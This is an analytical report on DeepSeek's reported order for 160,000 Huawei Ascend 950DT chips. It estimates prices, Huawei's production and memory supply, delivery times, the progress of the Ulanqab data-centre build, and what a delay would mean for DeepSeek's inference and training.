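DeepSeek's standing with the state has probably improved since then. Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined its October funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found China Mobile, China Telecom and Tencent listed as investors in company registration records. All three have an interest in DeepSeek's success, but they also need accelerators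 themselves. Tencent provided about 9.6% of the money in an investment vehicle that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which gives it a stake of roughly 1.7% from that round. Tencent is unlikely to give up its place in Huawei's queue for a stake that small.

Huawei's best commercial reason to serve DeepSeek early is their joint engineering. The two companies designed the Ascend supernode together, with a focus on answering long prompts quickly and cheaply, according to 华侨网. They are also developing a 128-chip supernode with the Ascend 950, according to AI钦天监. On 30 September DeepSeek released free software components for Ascend chips, including a programming tool, mathematical libraries and software for communication between chips. It had already released matching components for Nvidia hardware. Other Ascend customers can use the new software, so Huawei gains sales from DeepSeek's work, as it did when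 V4 came out.

A single Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with about 5% of the 160,000 chips, would be enough for most of DeepSeek's work writing software and testing the new system. A large cluster running one of China's best-known models would be excellent publicity for Huawei, but the first few SuperPoDs would provide much of that benefit. The development work and publicity are therefore good reasons to deliver DeepSeek's first chips early, but much weaker reasons to put its whole order ahead of everyone else's.

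Huawei also has good reasons to keep supplying its other large customers. If it gave DeepSeek half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba would have to share the rest with the carriers, the computing centres and Huawei's own cloud. They might then put more money into rival chips, and Huawei could lose their business for years. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, competes with Huawei, so Huawei could favour Alibaba to keep it from relying on T-Head's chips, or supply it last to avoid helping a competitor.

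The timing of DeepSeek's data centre may matter more than these factors. If the site first opens in late 2027 or early 2028, as Bloomberg reported, most chips delivered in early 2027 would sit in storage. Huawei would do better to first supply customers with finished halls, who could use the chips immediately, unless DeepSeek could install its chips elsewhere in the meantime. DeepSeek will most likely get a few thousand chips early for engineering and the rest in instalments as its halls open.

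### What the price shows

In September Reuters' sources said that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, which contains the accelerator and some supporting components. That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on contract terms, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), so the July price must have been between about 167,000 and 208,000 yuan. Bloomberg reported a rise of about 60% in three months, which is compatible with this if prices were already rising in June. A customer buying 160,000 cards may pay less than the quoted prices. It is also unclear whether the quotes are for the version with 96 GB of memory or the one with 144 GB.

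A price rise this fast is strong evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show whether Huawei is passing on higher costs or charging more because it has more customers than it can supply. The sources blamed the cost of HBM. The price rose by about $6,000 to $12,000 per card, and Huawei uses about five HBM stacks for every card it sells, allowing for packaging losses. HBM would therefore account for the whole increase if the cost of each stack had risen by about $1,200 to $2,500 in two months.

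That is possible but looks high. The Shenzhen broker's price for HBM3E rose by roughly $3,500 in a year. At a steady pace, it would rise about $600 per stack in two months, or $3,000 per card, which is between a quarter and a half of the increase. The estimate is rough because memory prices may have risen faster in the summer, and Huawei probably gets most of its memory from CXMT on undisclosed terms.

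Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30% over the same two months, and MetaX and Iluvatar made similar increases. A shared rise in memory costs or a general shortage of accelerators would explain this well. In either case, buyers can't avoid Huawei's prices by switching to a cheaper Chinese supplier.

The H200 offers a better test, because Nvidia gets its memory from suppliers that can't legally sell advanced HBM to Huawei. In late October, the price quoted in mainland China for a server with eight H200s had about tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Memory has become more expensive worldwide, but hardly by enough to triple the price of a whole server. Most of the increase probably comes from Chinese buyers competing for the few H200s that Beijing lets in. The same buyers want the 950DT, so excess demand has probably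 raised its price too. This demand also accounts for some of the rise in HBM costs, since accelerator makers are outbidding one another for memory.

A university paid 437,350 yuan each for two H200s in October, 75% more than the quoted price of the 950DT. The H200 is about twice as fast at arithmetic, but its memory is only a fifth faster. At these prices, a 950DT costs about 10% more than an H200 per unit of arithmetic speed and about 30% less per unit of memory speed. The lower price per unit of memory speed makes the 950DT cheaper for decode on paper, so Huawei could probably charge inference customers more. Its long queue suggests that it has kept the price below what some buyers would pay, perhaps to protect its relations with customers and the government. Accepting the quoted price therefore doesn't guarantee that a customer will get chips.

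### The bill and how DeepSeek can pay it

At 250,000 yuan each, 160,000 cards would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), citing the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gave an early estimate of $2.56 billion, less than half that amount. The estimate was based on a price of about $16,000 per chip, which is below the lowest price implied for July.

| Price per card | Basis | Cost of 160,000 cards |
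|---|---|---|
| About 107,000 yuan ($16,000) | Early press estimate | 17 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) |
| 167,000 yuan | Lowest implied price in July | 27 billion yuan ($4 billion) |
| 208,000 yuan | Highest implied price in July | 33 billion yuan ($5 billion) |
| 250,000 yuan | Quoted price in September | 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) |

DeepSeek may have agreed a price before the summer, which could save it more than 10 billion yuan. But nobody has confirmed that it has a contract, and a supplier whose costs are rising would be reluctant to fix a price for chips it will deliver a year later. The table excludes the cost of cabinets, network equipment, cooling and buildings.

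Huawei's computing capacity has become expensive compared with Nvidia's. The hardware for ByteDance's project in Malaysia, including 36,000 Nvidia B200s, is expected to cost more than $2.5 billion. DeepSeek would pay more than twice as much for its Huawei chips alone and get about the same total arithmetic speed. But it would also get more than twice the total memory speed, so the difference in value is much smaller for inference.

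In June DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round (Li 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Founder Liang Wenfeng contributed a controlling share, and the main outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). DeepSeek planned to spend the money on the Ulanqab data centre, according to People's Daily Online. At the early estimate, the chips would have cost about a third of it. At September's price they would cost 80%, leaving 10 billion yuan for everything else at a one-gigawatt site that these chips would only partly fill.

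The company therefore needed more money, which it raised in October. The Information put this second round at nearly $16 billion, while Yicai Global cited reports of about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, and the registration records confirm the new investors' 17.3% stake but not what they paid. At the reported valuation, that stake would be worth about 106 billion yuan. This is close to the reported size of the round, but the valuation may have been calculated from that size.

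DeepSeek has raised about 155 billion yuan across both rounds. The chips would cost about a quarter of that at September's price, so it could afford them even if the price doubled. It could also offer Huawei a large advance payment, which might improve its place in the queue and help pay for memory. Its competitors can afford to do the same, though. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly ordered $35 billion of Nvidia graphics cards, almost six times what DeepSeek's 950DTs would cost.

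## How long delivery could take

The time DeepSeek has to wait for all its chips depends on how many 950DTs Huawei makes each month and what share of them DeepSeek gets:

months to deliver = 160,000 / (monthly 950DT output × DeepSeek's share)

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, or about 26,700 a month. At that rate, Huawei would have to give DeepSeek half of its output to fill the order in 12 months. With a quarter of the output, delivery would take 24 months. Nobody has published DeepSeek's share, so the table shows delivery times for three possible shares.

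| Case | 950DTs a month | 10% share | 25% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory setback, half of December's rate | 20,000 | 80 months | 32 months | 16 months |
| 320,000 made over 12 months | 26,700 | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2027, Chinese HBM split equally with the 960DT | 32,900 | 49 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| Rate with Chinese HBM in December 2026 | 40,000 | 40 months | 16 months | 8 months |
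| 320,000 made in six months | 53,300 | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2027, all Chinese HBM used for the 950DT | 65,800 | 24 months | 10 months | 5 months |

The six-month case assumes that Huawei made all 320,000 chips between July and December and then continued at the same rate. It probably can't sustain that rate, because the memory arriving in January is enough for only 40,000 to 50,000 chips a month. If DeepSeek received a quarter of that output, its order would take 13 to 16 months to fill.

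The table uses the average memory supply for 2027, but supply should grow from month to month. If Huawei splits its Chinese HBM equally between the 950DT and 960DT and supply keeps growing at the same pace, filling the order with a quarter share starting in January would take about 17 months instead of 19.

A memory setback would delay the order much more if it lasted. If output fell from 40,000 chips a month to 20,000 for six months and then recovered, DeepSeek, with a quarter of the supply, would wait 19 months for its full order instead of 16. If output never recovered, it would wait 32 months.

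These figures are for the 96 GB version. With the same share of Huawei's memory, an order for the 144 GB version would take at least 50% longer, so 16 months would become at least 24.

An older production goal, which also appears in a post on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, was about 100,000 950DTs. The goal may have covered only about three months, because Huawei's 2025 roadmap had the chip coming out in the fourth quarter of 2026. That would be about 33,000 chips a month, close to the middle of the table. If the goal was for a full year, the order would take 19 months even with DeepSeek as the only customer.

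### Why DeepSeek's share matters most

Doubling either the output or the share halves the delivery time. The share is less certain. Output in the table varies by a little over a factor of three, and outsiders can at least estimate it from memory production. The share could easily vary by a factor of five, and it depends on Huawei's internal decisions. Huawei could also change the share within weeks, while an extra wafer of memory takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator.

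A memory shortage would probably also make it harder for Huawei to give DeepSeek a large share of its chips, because Huawei would still have to supply its other large customers.

The delivery time of more than a year in Bloomberg's report means that DeepSeek would get fewer than about 13,300 chips a month on average. That is half of Huawei's output at the average rate for 2026, a third at December's rate, and a fifth if all of 2027's Chinese HBM goes into 950DTs. Bloomberg's sources may therefore have expected production to grow quickly, with most of the chips going to other customers.

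Huawei itself could be one of the largest competing users of these chips. Epoch AI expects a new building at Huawei's Horinger site to start operating in February 2028. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, which Epoch AI assumes will be 950DTs. It also assumes that Huawei will fill about 76% of the space, which would take about 76,000 chips. That is nearly half as many as DeepSeek ordered, and Huawei would need them at about the time DeepSeek's site is due to open.

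If DeepSeek received between a quarter and a third of Huawei's output at December's rate, delivery would take 12 to 16 months. This range fits Bloomberg's report and doesn't require Huawei to neglect its other customers, so it is a reasonable central case to compare with the construction schedule.

### The site in Ulanqab

DeepSeek wants to add one gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, about 350 km northwest of Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's July report. The company plans to build its own data centre there and rent additional space from other companies. Two people familiar with the project said DeepSeek was pushing to have at least some of the capacity running in late 2027 or early 2028.

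Epoch AI's projections for the new Horinger building imply that 76,000 950DTs, with the other equipment in their servers and network, would need 135 megawatts (MW), or nearly 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, DeepSeek's order would need about 280 MW, excluding cooling, which is a little over a quarter of the planned gigawatt.

DeepSeek has probably been using computing capacity in Ulanqab for some time. 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) reports that DeepSeek advertised jobs there in April for people to deliver and run data centres. The city's data bureau also lists it among companies with AI training projects in Ulanqab. The article's inference that DeepSeek has been using other companies' data halls is likely correct but unconfirmed.

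On 12 October, 22 computing projects were under way in one of Ulanqab's development zones, with nearly 30,000 workers, according to 凤凰网's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026). The article mentions DeepSeek's plan but doesn't report any progress on its halls. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported the August opening of the energy company Envision's campus there, which has a planned capacity of two gigawatts.

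Most of what companies have promised to build in Ulanqab does not exist yet. 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that commitments rose from 3.3 gigawatts to about 12.5 gigawatts in the year to June 2026. By August, developers had signed contracts for more than 7 million standard server racks and had built 650,000, about 9%. Some projects were waiting because the city was short of land quotas, the official allowances for building land. There is no report that DeepSeek's project is among them.

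### Whether the chips or the halls will be ready first

Alibaba builds data centres in Ulanqab from factory-made modules that already contain the power supply and liquid-cooled cabinets, and cranes lift them into place. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek们下一场战争，在这座五线小城悄悄开打* (2026) reports that the target is to build one in 100 days, although shortages of materials and components sometimes cause delays. Alibaba's fastest build, from empty site to finished data centre, took four and a half months, compared with about 12 months for a conventional data centre.

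Huawei has been much slower. Epoch AI estimates that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and that a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took 550 days. One Horinger building was almost structurally complete in February 2025, but Epoch AI saw no clear signs that it was fully operational until May 2026. Builders were still working on its cooling between those dates.

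If a building takes 550 days to construct and fill, work on the shell would have had to start by the end of June 2026 for it to be full by the end of 2027. A month after that date, Bloomberg's sources still described DeepSeek's data centre as a plan, and 凤凰网 wrote in August that the company was recruiting engineers to design it. At Huawei's speed, DeepSeek's own halls would not be full before 2028. To open a hall in 2027, DeepSeek would have to build considerably faster, perhaps with modules like Alibaba's.

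Supplying power to the data centre could take longer than constructing it. Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide, told ifeng (凤凰网) that power infrastructure often takes three to five years to put in place. Ulanqab has plenty of wind and solar power, but a new gigawatt-scale site still needs power lines and substations. It is not known whether DeepSeek has secured a grid connection.

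The next table assumes that deliveries begin in January 2027 and continue at a steady rate. The figures in brackets show how much power the delivered chips and their supporting equipment would need.

| Total delivery time | Delivered by end of September 2027 | By end of December 2027 | By end of March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 120,000 (210 MW) | 160,000 (280 MW) | 160,000 (280 MW) |
| 16 months | 90,000 (160 MW) | 120,000 (210 MW) | 150,000 (270 MW) |
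| 32 months | 45,000 (80 MW) | 60,000 (110 MW) | 75,000 (130 MW) |

Epoch AI allows three months to install servers in a finished building, so a hall that opens at the end of December needs its chips by about the end of September. If delivery took 16 months, DeepSeek would have 90,000 chips by then, while a first hall of 100 MW would need only about 56,000. Even if delivery took 32 months, DeepSeek could fill most of that hall.

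If the chips started arriving in early 2027, a delivery time of 12 to 16 months would therefore not delay the site's opening, and many of the chips would arrive before the building was ready. Huawei's deliveries would delay DeepSeek only if nearly 300 MW of halls were ready by the beginning of 2028, which looks optimistic for a project that was still hiring designers in August 2026.

The starting date matters more here than the total delivery time. If Huawei delivered 10,000 chips a month but didn't begin until October 2027, DeepSeek would have only 30,000 by the end of that year and would get the last ones in January 2029. Data center halls that already have power could then stand empty through much of 2028.

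Rented halls are an exception, because DeepSeek could use chips there as soon as they arrived. A shortage in early 2027 would immediately reduce the computing capacity available to it, long before its own site was due to open. At Alibaba's data centre, 凤凰网's reporter saw rows of modules that did not yet have their chips, so some companies in Ulanqab already have more finished space than accelerators. But 凤凰网 reported in the same article that customers had long since taken the halls available on the open market. DeepSeek would need to have reserved space already or find a landlord willing to build for it.

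### ByteDance's part-filled order

Huawei has been slow to fill a large order before. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 but had received only about 30% of them when Reuters reported on the deal, according to Zuhair's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI Chips*. Zuhair attributed the shortfall to Huawei's limited supply.

The report appeared in the same year that ByteDance placed the order, so Huawei may have delivered many of the remaining chips later. The agreed delivery dates are not public. But the case does show that Huawei accepts orders it can't fill quickly and delivers them in parts.

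ByteDance's order was smaller relative to Huawei's production. It was for about a fifth of all the Ascend chips shipped in 2024, which Patel and colleagues put at 507,000. DeepSeek's order is for half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. For the order to equal a fifth of 2027 production, Huawei would have to make close to 800,000 of the chips that year, which would require using all its Chinese HBM for them.

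The 2024 shortage probably had a different cause. US controls on HBM had not yet taken effect, so low yields on the 910B's large compute dies are a more likely explanation than a lack of memory. The supply of Chinese HBM that Huawei needs for the 950DT could grow much faster in 2027 than Huawei's supply of dies did in 2024, though production could also fall short of expectations.

ByteDance also planned to use the Ascend chips for less demanding inference and had many Nvidia chips for other work, so it could tolerate slow delivery. DeepSeek can too, until its data halls are ready. If 30% of its order had arrived by the time the site opened, it would have 48,000 chips, enough to fill about 85 MW of capacity.

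### The Ascend 960DT

A newer chip will be on the market before Huawei finishes delivering the 950DTs. Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce. In September 2026, Peddie reported, Huawei split the chip into two versions and moved the planned launch of the decode and training version, the 960DT, forward three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. The launch date is weak evidence of when customers can get large numbers, but Huawei would have most of a year to increase production before DeepSeek's first halls opened.

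The 960DT has the same 288 GB of memory, 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2 PFLOPS in FP8 that Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* listed a year earlier, so Huawei did not bring the launch forward by giving the chip less memory. Its memory is 2.4 times as fast as the 950DT's, so about 67,000 of the new chips could do the decode work of all 160,000 in DeepSeek's order, and DeepSeek would need far fewer packages and cabinets.

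Replacing the order with 67,000 960DTs would not necessarily require less memory. Those chips would contain about 19 million GB, which is 25% more than the original order would at 96 GB per chip and 17% less than it would at 144 GB. If a 960DT needs twice as much compute-die area as a 950DT, as it may on the same manufacturing process, the replacement order would use only about a sixth less silicon. Switching to the newer chip would therefore speed up delivery only if its memory came from a different source.

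That may be Huawei's plan, since ServerNews relays reports that the 960DT will use Huawei's own HiZQ memory. But the November report cited by Stan said that the chip would rely largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which US rules bar from sale to China, and that Huawei had asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The chip's specifications are compatible with that report, since eight standard 12-layer HBM3E stacks, with 36 GB and about 1.2 TB/s each, would provide its 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s. However, Huawei could also design its own memory to reach the same figures.

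Using foreign memory in the 960DT would mostly help the 950DT order. With a quarter share, DeepSeek would wait about 10 months in the best case for 2027, compared with 19 months if the two chips shared the Chinese HBM equally.

Using foreign memory for the 960DT would probably still reduce 950DT output, because some 950DTs probably use smuggled HBM too. If Huawei moved the memory for all 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's speculative estimate to the 960DT and nothing else changed, 950DT output would fall to 20,000 a month. If DeepSeek received a quarter of that output, its order would take 32 months to fill instead of 24. Growth in Chinese memory production should more than make up for this in 2027 unless CXMT has production problems.

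DeepSeek might also have to find memory for its own 960DTs, although no report names it among the customers Huawei asked. At eight stacks per chip, 67,000 chips would need about 536,000 stacks, not counting packaging losses. These would cost about $2.1 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 per stack. DeepSeek has the money, but buying that many from smugglers would be risky for a company that 虎嗅网 reports is preparing to list in Shanghai. Smugglers may not be able to supply that many anyway.

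DeepSeek could use both chips at the site. The 160,000 950DTs would leave room for hundreds of megawatts of other equipment, which could include 960DTs added later. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek is also developing its own inference chip with SMIC, which could eventually take some of the space. A long delay is the most likely reason for DeepSeek to give up part of the 950DT order. If Huawei still owed it 80,000 chips in 2028, about 33,000 960DTs would offer the same total memory speed as those chips, so DeepSeek would have little reason to insist on the older model.

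## What a delay would mean for DeepSeek's computing plans

On paper, the 160,000 chips can do as much arithmetic as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in the first half of 2026 that the company had the equivalent of roughly 20,000 H100s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. The order would raise that capacity about fivefold. If Huawei delivered 10,000 chips a month, each month's shipment would add the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, a quarter of the capacity Liang reported.

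Liang's number comes from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when Fortune (2026) carried its report in July, and Liang had not confirmed it, according to The Low Down, a newsletter that translated parts of the transcript. But he reportedly paused a funding round out of frustration with the leak, and he would have had less reason to do that if the transcript were fabricated.

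### How much capacity is at stake

The table compares the order with other clusters. The figures for all sites except DeepSeek's are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All of DeepSeek's capacity, according to the transcript | First half of 2026 | 20,000 |
| Google Papillion, then the world's largest | August 2024 | 80,000 |
| DeepSeek's order | Not yet delivered | 81,000 |
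| Huawei Horinger | November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, projected | February 2028 | 141,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, then the world's largest | June 2025 | 300,000 |

The order matches the current capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, but Horinger is still growing. Epoch AI expects it to reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents around the end of 2026, when another building opens. By early 2028, when DeepSeek hopes to have its own site partly running, the order would equal less than 60% of Horinger's capacity. The gap is widening faster outside China, where the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, each seven months of delay would halve the order's size relative to the largest site.

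H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they understate the order's capacity for decode, which depends more on memory speed. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) compares the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a version of the B300 for large rack systems. The next table applies the paper's ratios to the whole order.

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 | GB300s that would match the order |
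|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 2 | 80,000 |
| Inference throughput | 2.9 to 3.3 | 48,000 to 55,000 |
| Arithmetic speed | About 5 | 32,000 |
| Training throughput | 8 to 10 | 16,000 to 20,000 |

So the same chips are about three times as useful for inference as for training. The ratios for inference and training come from Cunningham's model and are less certain than those for memory and arithmetic, which follow from the specifications. His training ratio is high partly because the chips in a training cluster have to exchange updates constantly, and Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

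### Why users would notice first

DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for inference, which is harder to postpone than training because users expect a chatbot to answer right away. If too few chips are available, the company has to slow the service down, turn requests away or charge more.

DeepSeek has already had to limit its largest model. V4, which came out in April, has a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, and a Flash version with 284 billion. DeepSeek stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format, so V4-Pro's take up at least 800 GB. Holding them requires at least nine 950DTs of the 96 GB version, plus more memory for users' conversations. V4-Flash's weights fit on two. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could in theory process about 24 trillion tokens a day with Flash, but only 6.9 trillion with Pro.

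DeepSeek acknowledged the constraint when it released V4 in April. It said V4-Pro's price could fall significantly in the second half of 2026, once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 supernodes in volume, The Manila Times reported. It offered developers a 75% discount on the new model until 5 May. In September, CBINEWS still described V4-Pro's throughput as limited and said the large price cut was yet to come. CBINEWS may have been repeating the April statement, but DeepSeek is unlikely to have left that statement uncorrected if it had already cut the price.

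DeepSeek has developed its smaller model, Flash, faster than Pro. At the end of July it released an updated V4-Flash of the same size, which it said beat the preview version of V4-Pro on several tests of coding and agent work. It had not yet released the official V4-Pro. By the end of November DeepSeek was serving V4.1 Flash. A company short of chips would be expected to update its small model, but small models are also quicker and cheaper to improve. DeepSeek also charges less at off-peak times, which encourages customers to use chips that would otherwise be idle. Companies with plenty of capacity do this too, so the discount is weak evidence of a shortage.

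Existing services could probably continue without the new chips. Cunningham uses DeepSeek's estimated revenue and its prices to put demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. He thinks 16,000 Ascend chips running mostly Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion a day, after allowing for breakdowns and uneven traffic. Huawei had allocated roughly 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, according to the leaked minutes discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The minutes evidently don't specify the version, but the 950DT had not yet launched, so the allocation probably consisted of 950PRs or chips for later delivery.

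The reported order is ten times as large. It would let DeepSeek offer V4-Pro widely, serve AI agents that work through long tasks, and later run larger models. A delay would mainly hold back this growth.

Liang played down the company's need for Huawei chips. According to ChinaTalk, he said that the larger internet companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. If so, a delay would hurt DeepSeek less than its rivals. But he was speaking to investors who had many doubts about Chinese chips. The limits on V4-Pro and DeepSeek's reported appeal to officials also suggest a more urgent need.

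### The first measurements from the 950DT

On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. The company said the system was already handling substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published measurements from two hours of operation on 950DT machines, and 凤凰网 reported them in detail.

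| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input per request | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input served from cache | 97.2% |
| Median time to the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed for each stream | 137.9 tokens a second |
| Prefill per card, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Prefill per card, including cached tokens | 929,600 tokens a second |
| Revenue per card at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan an hour |

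These results are good for users. An answer usually began after about a quarter of a second and then appeared far faster than anyone can read. However, the results depend heavily on the cache. An AI agent resends its whole history with every step, and the system can reuse stored intermediate results for the old part. With 97.2% of the input in the cache, the chips had to process only about 2,800 of the 98,440 tokens in an average request. That takes one card about a tenth of a second at the measured prefill rate. Without the cache, the same card would need almost four seconds to process the whole request.

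The cache also explains the difference between the two prefill rates. Only 2.8% of the tokens were new, so the higher rate includes almost 36 tokens for each one a card processed. Customers who send new documents with every request would get a much lower total rate from the same hardware.

The release proves that some 950DTs, which were due in the fourth quarter, are in commercial use, but it doesn't show how many. The machine's model name ends in 128, which probably refers to the 128-chip supernode that the two companies developed together. One such machine could have produced all the published figures. DeepSeek describes the traffic as large-scale, which could mean a few hundred cards or many thousands. At this cache rate, a fully loaded card doing only prefill could process about 80 billion input tokens a day, so 125 cards could process 10 trillion, the top of Cunningham's range for demand.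 DeepSeek would need more cards to generate the answers and run the free chatbot.

DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with another platform, which earned 318.1 yuan per card-hour, according to 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026). This figure is revenue, so the 950DT's lower number is a disadvantage, though 中财网 treats it as a cost advantage. DeepSeek did not name the other platform, but 凤凰网 infers that it was Nvidia's Blackwell generation, because DeepInfer's code lists a Blackwell chip among its hardware requirements. In that case, one Blackwell chip earns as much as 2.7 of the 950DTs, slightly fewer than the 2.9 to 3.3 in Cunningham's model. The comparison used public benchmark results for the other platform, so the conditions probably differed.

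### What late cards would cost

The revenue figure gives a rough maximum for the cost of a delay. If 10,000 cards arrive 30 days late, DeepSeek loses 720 hours of use from each:

10,000 cards × 720 hours × 117.9 yuan = about 850 million yuan

That is about $125 million. At the same rate, a card would take 88 days to earn back the 250,000 yuan price quoted in September, not counting the costs of electricity, buildings and staff.

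The real loss would be much smaller, because DeepSeek has far too few paying customers to keep all the cards that busy. Liang told investors that he hoped for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses in 2026, according to The Low Down. At 117.9 yuan an hour around the clock, about 3,200 cards would earn $500 million a year, and all 160,000 would earn almost 50 times as much. Revenue on that scale by 2028 would be extraordinary, even if demand for DeepSeek's models is growing quickly.

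DeepSeek would also serve some of the requests with chips it already has. If the late cards would have been busy half the time and DeepSeek could serve half of their users in other ways, the lost revenue falls from 850 million yuan to about 210 million. The lost profit would be smaller, since undelivered cards use no electricity. A card earns nothing until its data hall is ready, so a delay in early 2027 might cost little or no revenue.

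More chips should also lower DeepSeek's prices. The company has said it expects to charge less for V4-Pro once it has the supernodes, so multiplying today's revenue per card by a much larger number of cards overstates future revenue.

The actual figure could exceed this maximum, which uses off-peak prices. A card earns more per hour at peak times, when a shortage is also most likely to make DeepSeek turn away paying customers. A card running V4-Pro could also earn more or less than one running V4.1 Flash. But prices would have to be many times the off-peak rate to make up for the lack of customers.

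The revenue lost during the shortage also doesn't include later losses from customers who switch to a competitor and stay there. These losses could be large for DeepSeek, since companies that have built their software around another model have little reason to switch back. No public data show how often customers leave for good.

### The effect on new models

A delay could slow down new models even if DeepSeek never trains a model on the 950DT. The company uses both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and DeepInfer runs on both. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek still appears to reserve its Nvidia chips for its most important training runs. Using Ascend chips to serve users leaves more Nvidia chips free for that training. If the Ascends arrive late, DeepSeek may have to serve users with Nvidia chips instead.

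Using Nvidia chips to cover for late 950DTs would take a disproportionate amount of capacity away from training, where Nvidia's advantage is much larger. If about 3,000 GB300s did the work of 9,000 late 950DTs, for example, DeepSeek would give up training capacity equal to that of 24,000 to 30,000 950DTs. DeepSeek's Nvidia fleet is not public and may consist largely of older chips such as the H100. The difference is smaller for those chips, but DeepSeek would still lose more training capacity than the number of late chips suggests.

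If DeepSeek had to use 3,000 GB300s for inference for three months, it would lose roughly the computing time needed for the final training run of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cunningham estimates that this run took about 2.4×10²⁵ operations, assuming Moonshot trained the model on 35 trillion tokens. In theory, 50,000 GB300s could do this in around five days, so 3,000 would need about 83. The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, with the rest going to experiments, smaller test models and later refinement.

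Whether this happens depends on Liang's priorities. ChinaTalk reports that he devotes the vast majority of resources to research, and the company once considered closing its consumer products. He would probably rather limit users than take chips from training. But his investors will want revenue, and he told them that selling access to the models could support a listed company if research stalled. That makes it harder for him to neglect paying customers for long.

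Computing capacity isn't the only limit on DeepSeek's progress. According to The Low Down's translation, Liang said the main gap with American companies in post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training, was high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips was the limiting factor there. If he was right, a delay would do little harm to that part of the work.

Other parts of post-training could use the 950DT directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, another system scores them, and the model learns from the results. Generating the attempts takes most of the time, and it is ordinary inference. A late delivery would leave DeepSeek with fewer chips for that step, whatever hardware it uses for the initial training.

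### Training on Ascend since R2

In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips but had to give up. That September, Patel and colleagues wrote that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still served most of its tokens. The episode shows that having enough chips doesn't help much if the software and the connections between the chips are unreliable.

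The software has improved greatly since then. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They cite the work of DeepSeek's engineers and pressure to build an entirely Chinese system, but neither reason indicates how reliably tens of thousands of 950DTs would train a model for months.

Epoch AI is less optimistic. It describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers who can get Western chips to prefer them for training for at least the next few years. Both views could be right, because DeepSeek employs some of the best engineers for this kind of work and may be able to train on Ascend well before most other companies can.

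Meituan's 50,000-chip run for its LongCat model is the best evidence that large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. Meituan says the run finished without a serious failure that forced it to go back to an earlier version. Cunningham considers this technically plausible, and he infers from the chips' memory size that they were probably of the same class as Huawei's older 910B. But Meituan has not disclosed how long the training took or how much time it lost to breakdowns, and the model is well behind the best ones.

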